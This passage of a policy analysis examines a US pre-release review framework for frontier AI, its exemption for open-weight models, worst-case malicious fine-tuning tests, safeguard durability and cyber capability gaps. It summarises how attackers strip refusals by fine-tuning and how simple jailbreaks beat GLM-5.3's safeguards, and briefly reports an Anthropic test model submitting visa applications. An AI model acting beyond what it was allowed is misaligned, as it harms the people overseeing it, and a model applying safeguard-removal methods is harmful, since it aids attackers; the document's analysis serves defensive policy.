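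Exemption 3 applies where another statute requires secrecy, and the government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information. Exemption 5 covers presidential communications, legal advice and internal deliberation. Courts have generally not let agencies use the deliberation protection to hide rules they actually apply, so the government's claim to that protection looks stronger for the draft order than for a finished framework.

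The index lists only seven pages for the framework, so the framework probably leaves much to the judgement of whoever runs the review. The government identified the draft order of 24 May as the record that deals with its legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE, so it seems to have found no separate legal opinion among the records it searched. A voluntary scheme may not need one, since officials are free to ask companies for help, but the question of legal authority becomes pressing if companies can't realistically refuse.

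The index also helps explain how trusted partners are chosen. The government says their names come from confidential customer lists that it received for national security purposes. Developers therefore seem to propose some of their own customers, and officials clear them. This suits a company that sells access to a closed model, but many developers that publish weights have no customer list to submit. The complaint also notes that independent and open-source software developers have no apparent way to become trusted partners themselves.

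Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these exemptions by 6 November, and the government had not published the framework by early December.

### Which models have gone through review

No official list of reviewed models exists, so the record depends on what companies and unnamed officials choose to disclose. Forlini names four models that the government dealt with before the framework was ready. In June the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then worked with the company on the models' security before they returned to the market. Officials also worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 debuted on 9 July. On 21 July Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

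The trusted-partner step was also in use before its rules were finished. According to Protect Democracy, Anthropic at first restored access to Mythos 5 only for organisations that government agencies had designated as trusted partners. The earliest of the 28 withheld messages dates from 25 June, a day before OpenAI confirmed that only government-vetted users would get GPT-5.6 at first. The model's general debut was on 9 July, so the restricted stage would have lasted about two weeks.

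There is less evidence for the months after 1 August. The latest withheld message dates from 17 September, so officials were still clearing partners then. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos 5.1 that month is consistent with the framework's last step. None of this shows that a particular model went through the framework as written. The government has not publicly confirmed designating any model a covered frontier model, or reported what a review found.

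In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) listed matters still unsettled in mid-October, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The Clayton task force

In early October Trump gave the wider question of how to govern AI to a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies.

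The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day countdown ending on 12 February 2027. It also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) says the report will cover "model control and accountability" as well as biosecurity, other dual-use applications of AI, and the protection of computer networks and essential infrastructure. The testing scheme so far measures only hacking, but it could add biology if it takes up the council's advice.

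The most concrete plan is a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the vice chairs, is to build it, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Clayton and the national cyber director will also run a working group on an accord that AI chief executives signed with Trump in September and that he calls "morally binding".

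Such reporting would go beyond the June framework, because a developer would have to keep telling the government about a model's behaviour after the 30 days ended. It is also easier to apply to a closed model than to downloaded weights.

Stan, citing Bloomberg, reported that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. On 26 October the task force was still shaping the government's relationship with developers, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). By early December the task force had announced no change to the June order, the threshold or the 30-day window, and developers could still decline a review.

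## What testing has to cover when the weights will be published

A closed model's developer can still act on problems that surface after release. OpenAI reversed an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, one of two open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025, which users were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it couldn't withdraw the copies people already had.

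Repairs run into the same problem. When the host of a closed model fixes a flaw, every user gets the fix. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a corrected version of an open model reaches only the people who choose to install it. Anyone who was exploiting the flaw will keep the old version. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.ai, which develops the GLM models and publishes frontier weights.

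The developer also can't see how people use the model after publication, so it can't spot a pattern of misuse, close an account or trace an attack to a customer. If testers miss a dangerous ability, the developer may not learn of it until someone has been harmed.

### Testing what the model could become

Refusal training may stop a casual user but not a skilled one, and the casual user can then benefit from the skilled one's work. Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team could strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

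A test of the model as shipped gives only a minimum estimate of the danger. The decision to publish should depend mainly on how much a capable attacker could get out of the weights by training them further. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower measured ability than a closed one. A score that is acceptable for a closed model, which has filters and account checks, could be a good reason not to publish the weights.

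Worst-case tests also need more access than an ordinary evaluation because testers have to retrain the model, which requires either the weights or a training service on the developer's own servers. CAISI often receives versions with reduced safeguards, but testing these only shows what a model can already do, not what it could do after retraining.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats testing under malicious fine-tuning as a requirement for open-weight models, but adds that it remains unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously. Attackers can choose among so many kinds of training data and settings that testing every combination is impractical. They can also merge two models or compress one, and Casper and colleagues note that research on tamper resistance has focused on fine-tuning and largely neglected these other changes.

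### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to make the larger of its two gpt-oss models as dangerous as it could before releasing them, and published the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). It assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, and trained one version further in biology and another in hacking. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while the model kept its general ability. OpenAI did not release the altered versions.

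The team compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own benchmarks and did worse on the others. It answered written questions well but remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the biology version did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

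The extra training made much less difference in hacking. On professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must break into a system to retrieve a hidden string, the score rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon, which practice at hacking didn't fix. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per professional challenge to reach a 75% success rate. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching open-source code on a private machine, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

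OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in either field, and the company published the weights.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that outside reviewers examined the method before publication. The evaluation group METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang saw an early draft of the paper and non-public details of the training, and had an hour to question the paper's authors. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. For example, it added training data on protocol errors and wrote a new test from laboratory procedures that were not available online.

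OpenAI still did the hostile training itself, with internal software. This probably made the simulated attacker stronger than most real ones, but it also meant the company controlled the main evidence on its own release. A government that wanted to check the result would need training methods about as good as the developer's.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training data was fairly small, their agents had only basic tools, and they didn't try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also didn't give other open models the same hostile training, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could be and may have made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

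The comparison also changed during the work. At first OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, which scored lower than the altered gpt-oss on SecureBio's tests. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking then came out, and OpenAI found in follow-up comparisons that they were competitive with its altered model in biology. This strengthened the case for release, although gpt-oss itself was no safer. This is a weakness of judging a model only by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already download. Each developer can point to the previous release, and a series of small increases in risk can lead to a very dangerous model. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend looking at absolute risk as well.

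The reassuring result is also more than a year old. Even after hostile training, gpt-oss was too weak to be very dangerous. Open models have since become much better at cyber tasks, so the same test on a 2026 model could easily come out differently.

It is hard to tell how many developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release, but their survey draws mostly on models from 2025 and earlier. By November 2026, Tse and colleagues were calling such tests a necessary step. They would reserve the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and ask for only a simplified evaluation of models well below the frontier. Under their proposal, a university group with a modest model would not need to run OpenAI's experiment, which it could not afford.

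### Safeguards that survive further training

The results of worst-case testing would be less alarming if developers could build lasting safeguards. Most attempts so far have added protection after the main training, by teaching a finished model to refuse or "unlearn" a subject. Casper and colleagues report that when independent teams attack these defences, the best withstand several hundred steps (weight updates) of hostile fine-tuning, while their inventors often report thousands or tens of thousands. A government should probably not rely much on a developer's claim that a safeguard is durable until somebody else has attacked it.

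Another approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They searched the training documents for terms associated with biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document that the search flagged, about 8% of the main collection. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

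They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (fragments of text) from relevant scientific papers. That was more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless text didn't teach the filtered models the biology either, although it quickly undid the added safeguards.

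O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about how much protection this gives. Their longest attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone able to run 100 training steps can probably run several thousand. They think the main obstacle for an attacker may be getting good training data. The public dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to build. That dataset covers related but fairly harmless biology, and dangerous data may be harder to assemble.

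The filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers gave them a relevant passage, and an attacker could supply such passages by connecting a model to a search tool. A second safeguard, added after training, prevented this on its own, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and supplied the text. The tests were mostly multiple-choice questions put to small models, and a cleverer attack might have done better.

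Results elsewhere are mixed. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model without that halving. Halving the share of biology data may leave enough to learn from. Filtering also did poorly in Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers had left out hazardous data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that, even without further training, Evo 2's internal representations predicted virulence and the effects of mutations about as well as a model trained without filtering.

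Hacking may be the hardest case, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities so closely tied to useful ones. This is awkward for American policy, because testing under the June order measures only hacking, while the best evidence for a durable safeguard comes from biology.

### How long a mistake lasts

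A simple calculation suggests how much irreversibility matters. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model has a serious flaw that testers missed, such as an ability to break into a common type of industrial equipment. If it does, misuse causes $2 million of harm a day for as long as attackers can use the model and defenders have no answer. The expected harm is then:

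probability of a serious flaw × harm per day × days exposed

The developer of a closed model notices the misuse and withdraws the model after 18 days. The developer of an open model can't withdraw it, so the harm continues until the owners repair the equipment, which takes about 200 days.

| Invented figures | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a serious flaw | 5% | 5% |
| Harm per day if the flaw exists | $2 million | $2 million |
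| Days exposed | 18 | 200 |
| Expected harm | $1.8 million | $20 million |
| Expected harm avoided by a test that halves the probability | $0.9 million | $10 million |

The open model's expected harm is about 11 times the closed model's, entirely because of the longer exposure. To match the closed model, the developer would have to reduce the chance of a serious flaw from 5% to 0.45%. The same test is also worth 11 times as much for the open model, provided the developer acts on the result. If the test delayed release by 30 days, it would be worth doing for the open model as long as each day of delay cost the public less than about $333,000 in lost benefits. For the closed model, the limit would be $30,000.

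The sum leaves out the open model's benefits, including those to defenders. Security teams can adapt an open model and run it on their own machines, which Tse and colleagues say can speed up their response to incidents and make them less dependent on a few suppliers. If this prevented $60,000 of damage a day in the example, it would save $12 million over 200 days and cut the net expected harm to $8 million. At $100,000 a day, it would cancel the expected harm. Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends on which side adapts faster, and the answer may differ between a bank with a large security team and a rural water utility.

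The calculation also assumes that attackers have no substitute. If an equally capable model is already available for download, blocking this one prevents little harm. The harm per day also probably differs between the two models. A closed model may have millions of users on its first day, but it still has filters. Misuse of an open model may start slowly, while people obtain hardware and remove safeguards, and then grow. But outside researchers can examine open weights directly and may find the flaw sooner, which would shorten the 200 days.

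Expected cost is also a poor measure of catastrophic risk. A 0.1% chance of a $20 billion disaster has the same expected cost as the open model in the table, but few governments would treat the two alike. For an engineered pathogen, the number of days might hardly matter, because a single use could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### The 11 days before Kimi K3's weights came out

Developers can recover some control by releasing a model in stages. They might first offer it to a few testers, then to customers through their own servers, and publish the weights last. Until then, they can watch how people use the model, change its safeguards or decide not to publish the weights.

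Moonshot released Kimi K3 in two stages. It announced the model on 16 July 2026 and offered it through its own service, then published the weights on 27 July (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). K3 was close to the frontier. *China* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy AKE Group, says that independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several composite benchmarks, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

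Eleven days is enough time for outsiders to measure a hosted model's abilities and check whether it refuses harmful requests, as UK AISI and CAISI did for hacking. Without the weights, outsiders could not fully test what K3 might do after someone retrained it for harmful use. Moonshot could have made some of those tests possible without giving away a copy by letting outsiders train the model on Moonshot's servers.

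Moonshot itself had the weights before the announcement and could have started earlier. A company that had just trained the model could probably remove its refusals and repeat the existing tests in 11 days. But K3's size makes every experiment more expensive. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026). A tester would need about twenty 80-gigabyte chips to hold it in memory, while the larger gpt-oss model fits on one.

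K3's size also hinders misusers, but only partly. 李 (2026) reports in *Kimi K3全栈开源，创下平台成立以来最快发布增长纪录* that the hosting companies Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks had their systems ready for K3 on the day the weights came out. Someone without suitable hardware could soon rent access, although the host could apply its own filters and account checks.

Some of the work in OpenAI's study would be difficult to finish in 11 days. The researchers had to collect specialist data, write new tests and respond to outside reviewers. The US framework's window of up to 30 days would allow more time for this if the framework covered open models.

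There is even less time to repair a serious problem. Moonshot could have added more refusal training in 11 days, but users could remove it. Filtering the original training data would have a more lasting effect, but would mean retraining the model from the start. A bad result on the tenth day would leave a developer with little choice but to postpone the release or go ahead anyway.

Moonshot also had strong reasons not to postpone. It had promised the weights by 27 July, and nearly 3,700 developers were waiting to download them half an hour before they appeared, according to 李. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot had stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights would let other companies serve some of the customers it was turning away. A developer in this position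 loses money and goodwill each day it spends on further tests.

Z.ai describes a more cautious release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Citing the risk of misuse, it first gave the model to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then widened access through its own servers. It published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. These are the company's own claims, and it doesn't say whether the evaluations included hostile fine-tuning. The sequence is still better than Moonshot's in one respect, because publishing the weights depended on finishing the tests, while Moonshot had committed to a date.

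Other developers leave no time between announcing a model and releasing its weights. Amazon (2026) introduced its model Ergo and released the weights on the same day, 1 December. Any outside testing before such a release has to take place in private, with the developer's cooperation.

### When a derivative needs a fresh test

Once the weights are public, other people will alter them, and requiring a new test after every alteration would be impractical. Casper and colleagues say there are no good tools for evaluating thousands of models, and that even Hugging Face can struggle to find uploads that break its rules.

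Tse and colleagues suggest retesting a model after a material change in its training data, the methods used after its main training, its architecture, the tools it can use, or how the developer releases it. They recommend repeating only the tests that the change affects. These triggers suit a developer updating its own model, but they are too broad for derivatives made by other people, since nearly every derivative involves new training data.

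A good worst-case test of the original model can considerably reduce the need to test altered versions. Suppose a hospital trains K3 on its own discharge letters. The training may accidentally weaken the model's refusals, a risk that *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes even for well-meaning users. The hospital should check the altered model before staff rely on it. But a government concerned with large-scale misuse would learn little from another test if it had tested the original on the assumption that the refusals were gone.

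A derivative deserves a fresh test when it goes beyond what the first testers tried. Wallace and colleagues trained their hacking model on 264 competition challenges, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. If somebody trained gpt-oss on a large private collection of such flaws, the 2025 results would be weak evidence about the new model. The same would be true if the maker of a derivative spent far more on computing than the testers assumed an attacker would, merged it with another strong model, or gave it tools that the testers left out.

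The original model sometimes needs retesting even if nobody has changed it, because new methods can draw more ability out of old weights. A model that passed in 2025 might fail in 2027. Copies already downloaded can't be recalled, but defenders can use the result to decide what to repair first, and hosting sites have a reason to remove the model.

Testers also have to know what a derivative was made from, and its maker may not disclose this. Researchers have begun to reconstruct a model's ancestry from its weights alone. If those methods become reliable, a government could match an unlabelled upload to its original, look up the original's worst-case test result, and run new tests only on derivatives whose training or abilities that result doesn't cover.

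## The US exemption for open models and the arguments over it

President Trump's order of June 2026 did not distinguish between open and closed models. It defined a covered frontier model by its cyber abilities alone, so an open model that crossed the classified threshold would have been covered. Officials added the exemption when they wrote the framework.

### The exemption and its reported revision

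Technology companies were campaigning for open weights while officials were finishing the text. Fortune (2026) reported that a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter to policymakers on 24 July. The following week Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary, according to Mitchell. Nobody has shown that the letter or the meetings led to the exemption.

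The text that companies saw on 4 August protected open models in two ways, according to Axios. It defined a covered model as closed-source, and it said that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models once developers have released them. Because the second provision concerns only released models, officials could keep it and still ask for access before release if they changed the definition, which would not require a new order from the president.

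The White House seems to have kept open the option of testing open models from the start. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reported that open models might face review later if their abilities increased sharply. On 5 August Mitchell reported that extending the testing to open models was under consideration. By 13 August WIRED had reported that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026).

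The administration had announced no such change by early December. The text was still secret, so outsiders can't rule out an unannounced change. But the government's index of withheld records includes messages from as late as 17 September and lists only one version of the framework, dated 31 July, so officials had probably not completed a revised text by 17 September.

Because the framework is voluntary, the developer of an open model could decline a review even without the exemption. With the exemption, officials do not ask for a review, so they put no pressure on the developer to agree. The developer can still arrange a test with CAISI, whose agreements with companies are separate from the framework.

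### How far open models trail

The administration has not published its reasons for the exemption. The simplest explanation is that open models were not yet good enough at hacking to need a review. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) noted in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open models did not yet offer the same advanced capabilities as the "top-tier products" that the framework would cover.

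That was a fair description on 4 August. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 used 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, and measured how far each model got towards a working exploit. The Decoder reported that the leading US models averaged about 76% and that K3 trailed them by a wide margin, although it set a record for open models. CAISI had also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

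That description was soon out of date. In September Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had by then released with open weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could build complete exploits by itself, as could Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged in April to be too dangerous for general release. Anthropic has an interest in this finding because it sells access to closed models, but the research group Epoch AI reached a similar result on its own index of cyber skills. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives GLM-5.3 a score of 160, against 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview, both from April.

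*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in general ability using an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open model, it finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, and the best American open model was Amazon's Ergo, with 323. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

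UK AISI's latest comparison, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), covers three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on them as Mythos 5, which represented the frontier of closed models in June. Neither model completed the hardest network.

| Measure | Open model | Closed model or period it matched | Lag |
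|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, December (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| General ability, December (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days |
| Cyber index, October (Mantell and Stewart) | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier of March to April | 6–7 months |
| Short cyber tasks, July (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Simulated attacks, July (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
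| Simulated attacks, December (AISI) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months, counted to the release of the weights |

The lag between open and closed models depends partly on the day of measurement and partly on the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap grew by a day each day after that. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers of open models may be tuning them to the public tests. Closed developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, as Raschka notes, so the true lag could be larger.

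However, open models can be much cheaper for attackers to run. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts only help on tasks the cheaper model can sometimes complete, but on those tasks, a score based on a fixed number of attempts will understate what the attacker could do.

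Open models are still behind the frontier, and there is no clear sign that they are about to catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average gap in general ability at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. UK AISI thinks the cyber gap has broadly held since July. But open models' hacking skills are now strong enough to worry about, because the best of them match closed models that governments and developers treated as dangerous a few months earlier.

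### Fixed and moving thresholds

The order's benchmark suggests a fixed threshold for review, while the framework's term "state-of-the-art" suggests one that moves with the best models of the day. Whether a model that trails the best ones needs a review depends on which kind of threshold applies.

Epoch's cyber scores show how much it matters whether the threshold is fixed or moves with the best score. The government's real threshold is classified, so the two used here are hypothetical. One is fixed at 158, just above the score of GPT-5.4 from March. The other is always five points below the best score, so October's best score of 171 would put it at 166.

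| Model | Kind | Cyber score | Fixed line at 158 | Moving line in October, at 166 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March) | Closed | 157 | Outside | Outside |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 160 | Covered | Outside |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | Closed | 162 | Covered | Outside |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Closed | 165 | Covered | Outside |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 171 | Covered | Covered |

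In April, when the best score was Mythos Preview's 165, the moving line would have been 160. It would have covered Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, as well as GLM-5.3 if Z.ai had released it then. By October, GLM-5.3's score was six points below the line. The model would have been equally useful to an attacker in both months, apart from any fixes defenders had made in between.

More generally, a fixed line covers open models after a delay equal to their lag. If closed models pass it in April and open ones trail by six months, open models pass it in October and stay covered. A moving line covers a trailing model only if:

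lag in months × points the frontier gains per month ≤ allowed margin

The best closed models gained about 11 points in the six to seven months by which GLM-5.3 trailed them, or roughly 1.7 a month. If the line were set five points below the best closed model, an open model would have to come within about three months of it to be covered. If the lag stayed at six months and closed models kept improving at that rate, a line that moved with them would never cover an open model, however capable it became. Epoch warns that some of its scores rest on only a few tests, so a difference of one or two points should not decide whether a model is covered.

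This makes the revision WIRED reported hard to interpret. If "frontier-level" means as capable as the best closed models, officials could add open models to the framework and still review none of them for years. If it means the level of skill that alarmed officials in spring 2026, the best open models have already reached it or come very close.

A fixed threshold has a drawback too, because it covers more models every month, including those of small developers. After a year or two, it might cover models whose capabilities are no longer a threat because defenders have adapted. Governments also learn less from testing a model when others have already reached the same capabilities. In its 2024 report, the NTIA treated closed models as good indicators of what open ones might later do. By that reasoning, a government that reviewed Mythos Preview in April already knew roughly what GLM-5.3 would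 be able to do in the autumn, and defenders could use the months in between to prepare.

That argument works for the general level of skill, but officials still wouldn't know what a particular open model can do after an attacker retrains it, or when its weights will be released. A workable compromise would be a fixed threshold that officials raise when they have evidence that defences have improved. The scheme mainly aims to give defenders a head start on dangerous hacking tools, which depends little on whether a better tool exists elsewhere.

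### The case for leaving open models out

Some arguments for the exemption, most prominently competition with China, would hold even if open models caught up. Dahlkamp and colleagues describe the administration as trying to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States loses the technology race. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, has publicly championed open weights.

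Critics reply that the exemption may help Chinese developers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Axios that the best open models are mostly Chinese. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said that the framework could help Chinese open-source companies. But even without the exemption, Chinese developers would have little reason to join a voluntary American scheme. The policy adviser Joseph Hoefer called the framework a "pre-release cooperation mechanism" and said that restrictions on the use of Chinese models were a separate issue. If he is right, extending the framework to open models would add work for American developers but not for their Chinese rivals.

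By Raschka's figures, Ergo is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. A full 30-day pause for review before each release would add about a month to that gap, which would be a real handicap. A review that ran alongside the developer's own final tests would add much less.

The July letter makes the broadest case for open weights. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists 25 signers, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation and the security company CrowdStrike. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) puts the number at 32 and includes OpenAI. According to Xinhua's summary, the signers argue that open models strengthen competition, lower costs and let organisations keep control of their own data. They also say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks, and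 that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

Some of the signers stand to gain commercially. Axios points out that Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models. This interest doesn't make the arguments wrong, and an outside researcher who wants to study how a frontier model works has no commercial stake in agreeing with them.

However, the letter is about restrictions on open weights, and Xinhua's summary of it includes no objection to testing before release. The letter also appeared 11 days before companies saw the exemption. OpenAI and Microsoft both signed it and both have testing agreements with CAISI, so they evidently see no conflict between supporting open weights and letting the government examine models. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, also urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower AI costs across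 industries, as Dille (2026) reported on 2 December in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*. Access and lower costs are good reasons to let developers publish weights, but weaker reasons to skip a voluntary test, since developers remain free to publish afterwards.

Supporters of the exemption can reply that a voluntary test may not stay voluntary. After the government's treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI in June, a developer of open models might reasonably fear that a request for early access would become a request not to publish. This seems to be the best argument for the exemption, although the government could also address that fear by publishing a promise to end a review on a fixed date, whatever the result.

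Customers have reasons to want both open weights and tests. PYMNTS notes that banks, retailers and software companies like open models because they can control their costs, where their data is kept and how the model behaves. But under the current rules no open model can go through the federal review, so a bank that chooses one can't get a federally reviewed model. Some American developers might welcome a review that helped them win such customers.

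A review would be hardest on small developers, but most of them would fall below the threshold for now, because few small companies can train a model near the frontier. The best American open model comes from Amazon, which can easily afford a review. A start-up that did reach the threshold would need help, which the government could provide by doing the testing at its own expense.

The framework is also designed for developers that control access. During the trusted-partner stage of a closed model, the developer decides who may log in and can shut out a partner that breaks the rules. Nobody can do this for an open model after publication. The letter's signers consider that part of the appeal of open models, since no provider can later cut off a customer, but it also means that any conditions agreed with officials in a review would lapse on the day of release. Until that day, the developer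 of an open model holds the only copy and can share it as selectively as Anthropic shared Mythos Preview, so any head start for defenders has to come before release.

### The case against the exemption

The main objection is that nobody can recall published weights. Even the signers of the July letter acknowledge "real and distinct risks" of this kind. Anthropic, which Axios calls the industry's clearest public sceptic of frontier open-weight AI, cites GLM-5.3 as an example. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. They concluded that the release significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, but accept that defenders can also benefit.

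The best reply comes from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. In early October he argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos, and that more than a month after the release of its weights there was little public evidence of much change. He even said that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked in April.

A wave of critical software flaws then appeared, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and he doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive changes ahead. He still expected people to muddle through, and he pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. For example, to use one exploit that Epoch found with GLM-5.3, an attacker would have to set up a malicious website and get Firefox users to visit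 it.

Epoch's experiment also shows why a warning before release could be useful. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in its source code before the update reaches users. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. If the developers had known a month ahead that a downloadable model could do this, they might have shortened the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it.

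The evidence so far favors Lambert's argument about catastrophe, but it covers only two or three months, and skilled attackers do not always reveal themselves. It also has limited bearing on the American exemption, because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are Chinese and the framework probably would not have reached them even if it had covered open models. An American model that trails them adds little danger, because attackers can already download something better. The case for extending the framework to open models rests mostly on future releases. If an American company published the weights of a model well ahead of the Chinese ones, it would make new abilities available to everyone, and officials would have no agreed way to ask to examine the model before release.

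Another objection is that developers might publish weights to avoid a review. This is implausible for a company that makes its money by selling access to its models. Publishing would let competitors serve the same model, and few companies would give up that income to avoid a voluntary process of up to 30 days. It is more plausible for a company that makes its money from chips, advertising or cloud computing and is undecided about whether to publish.

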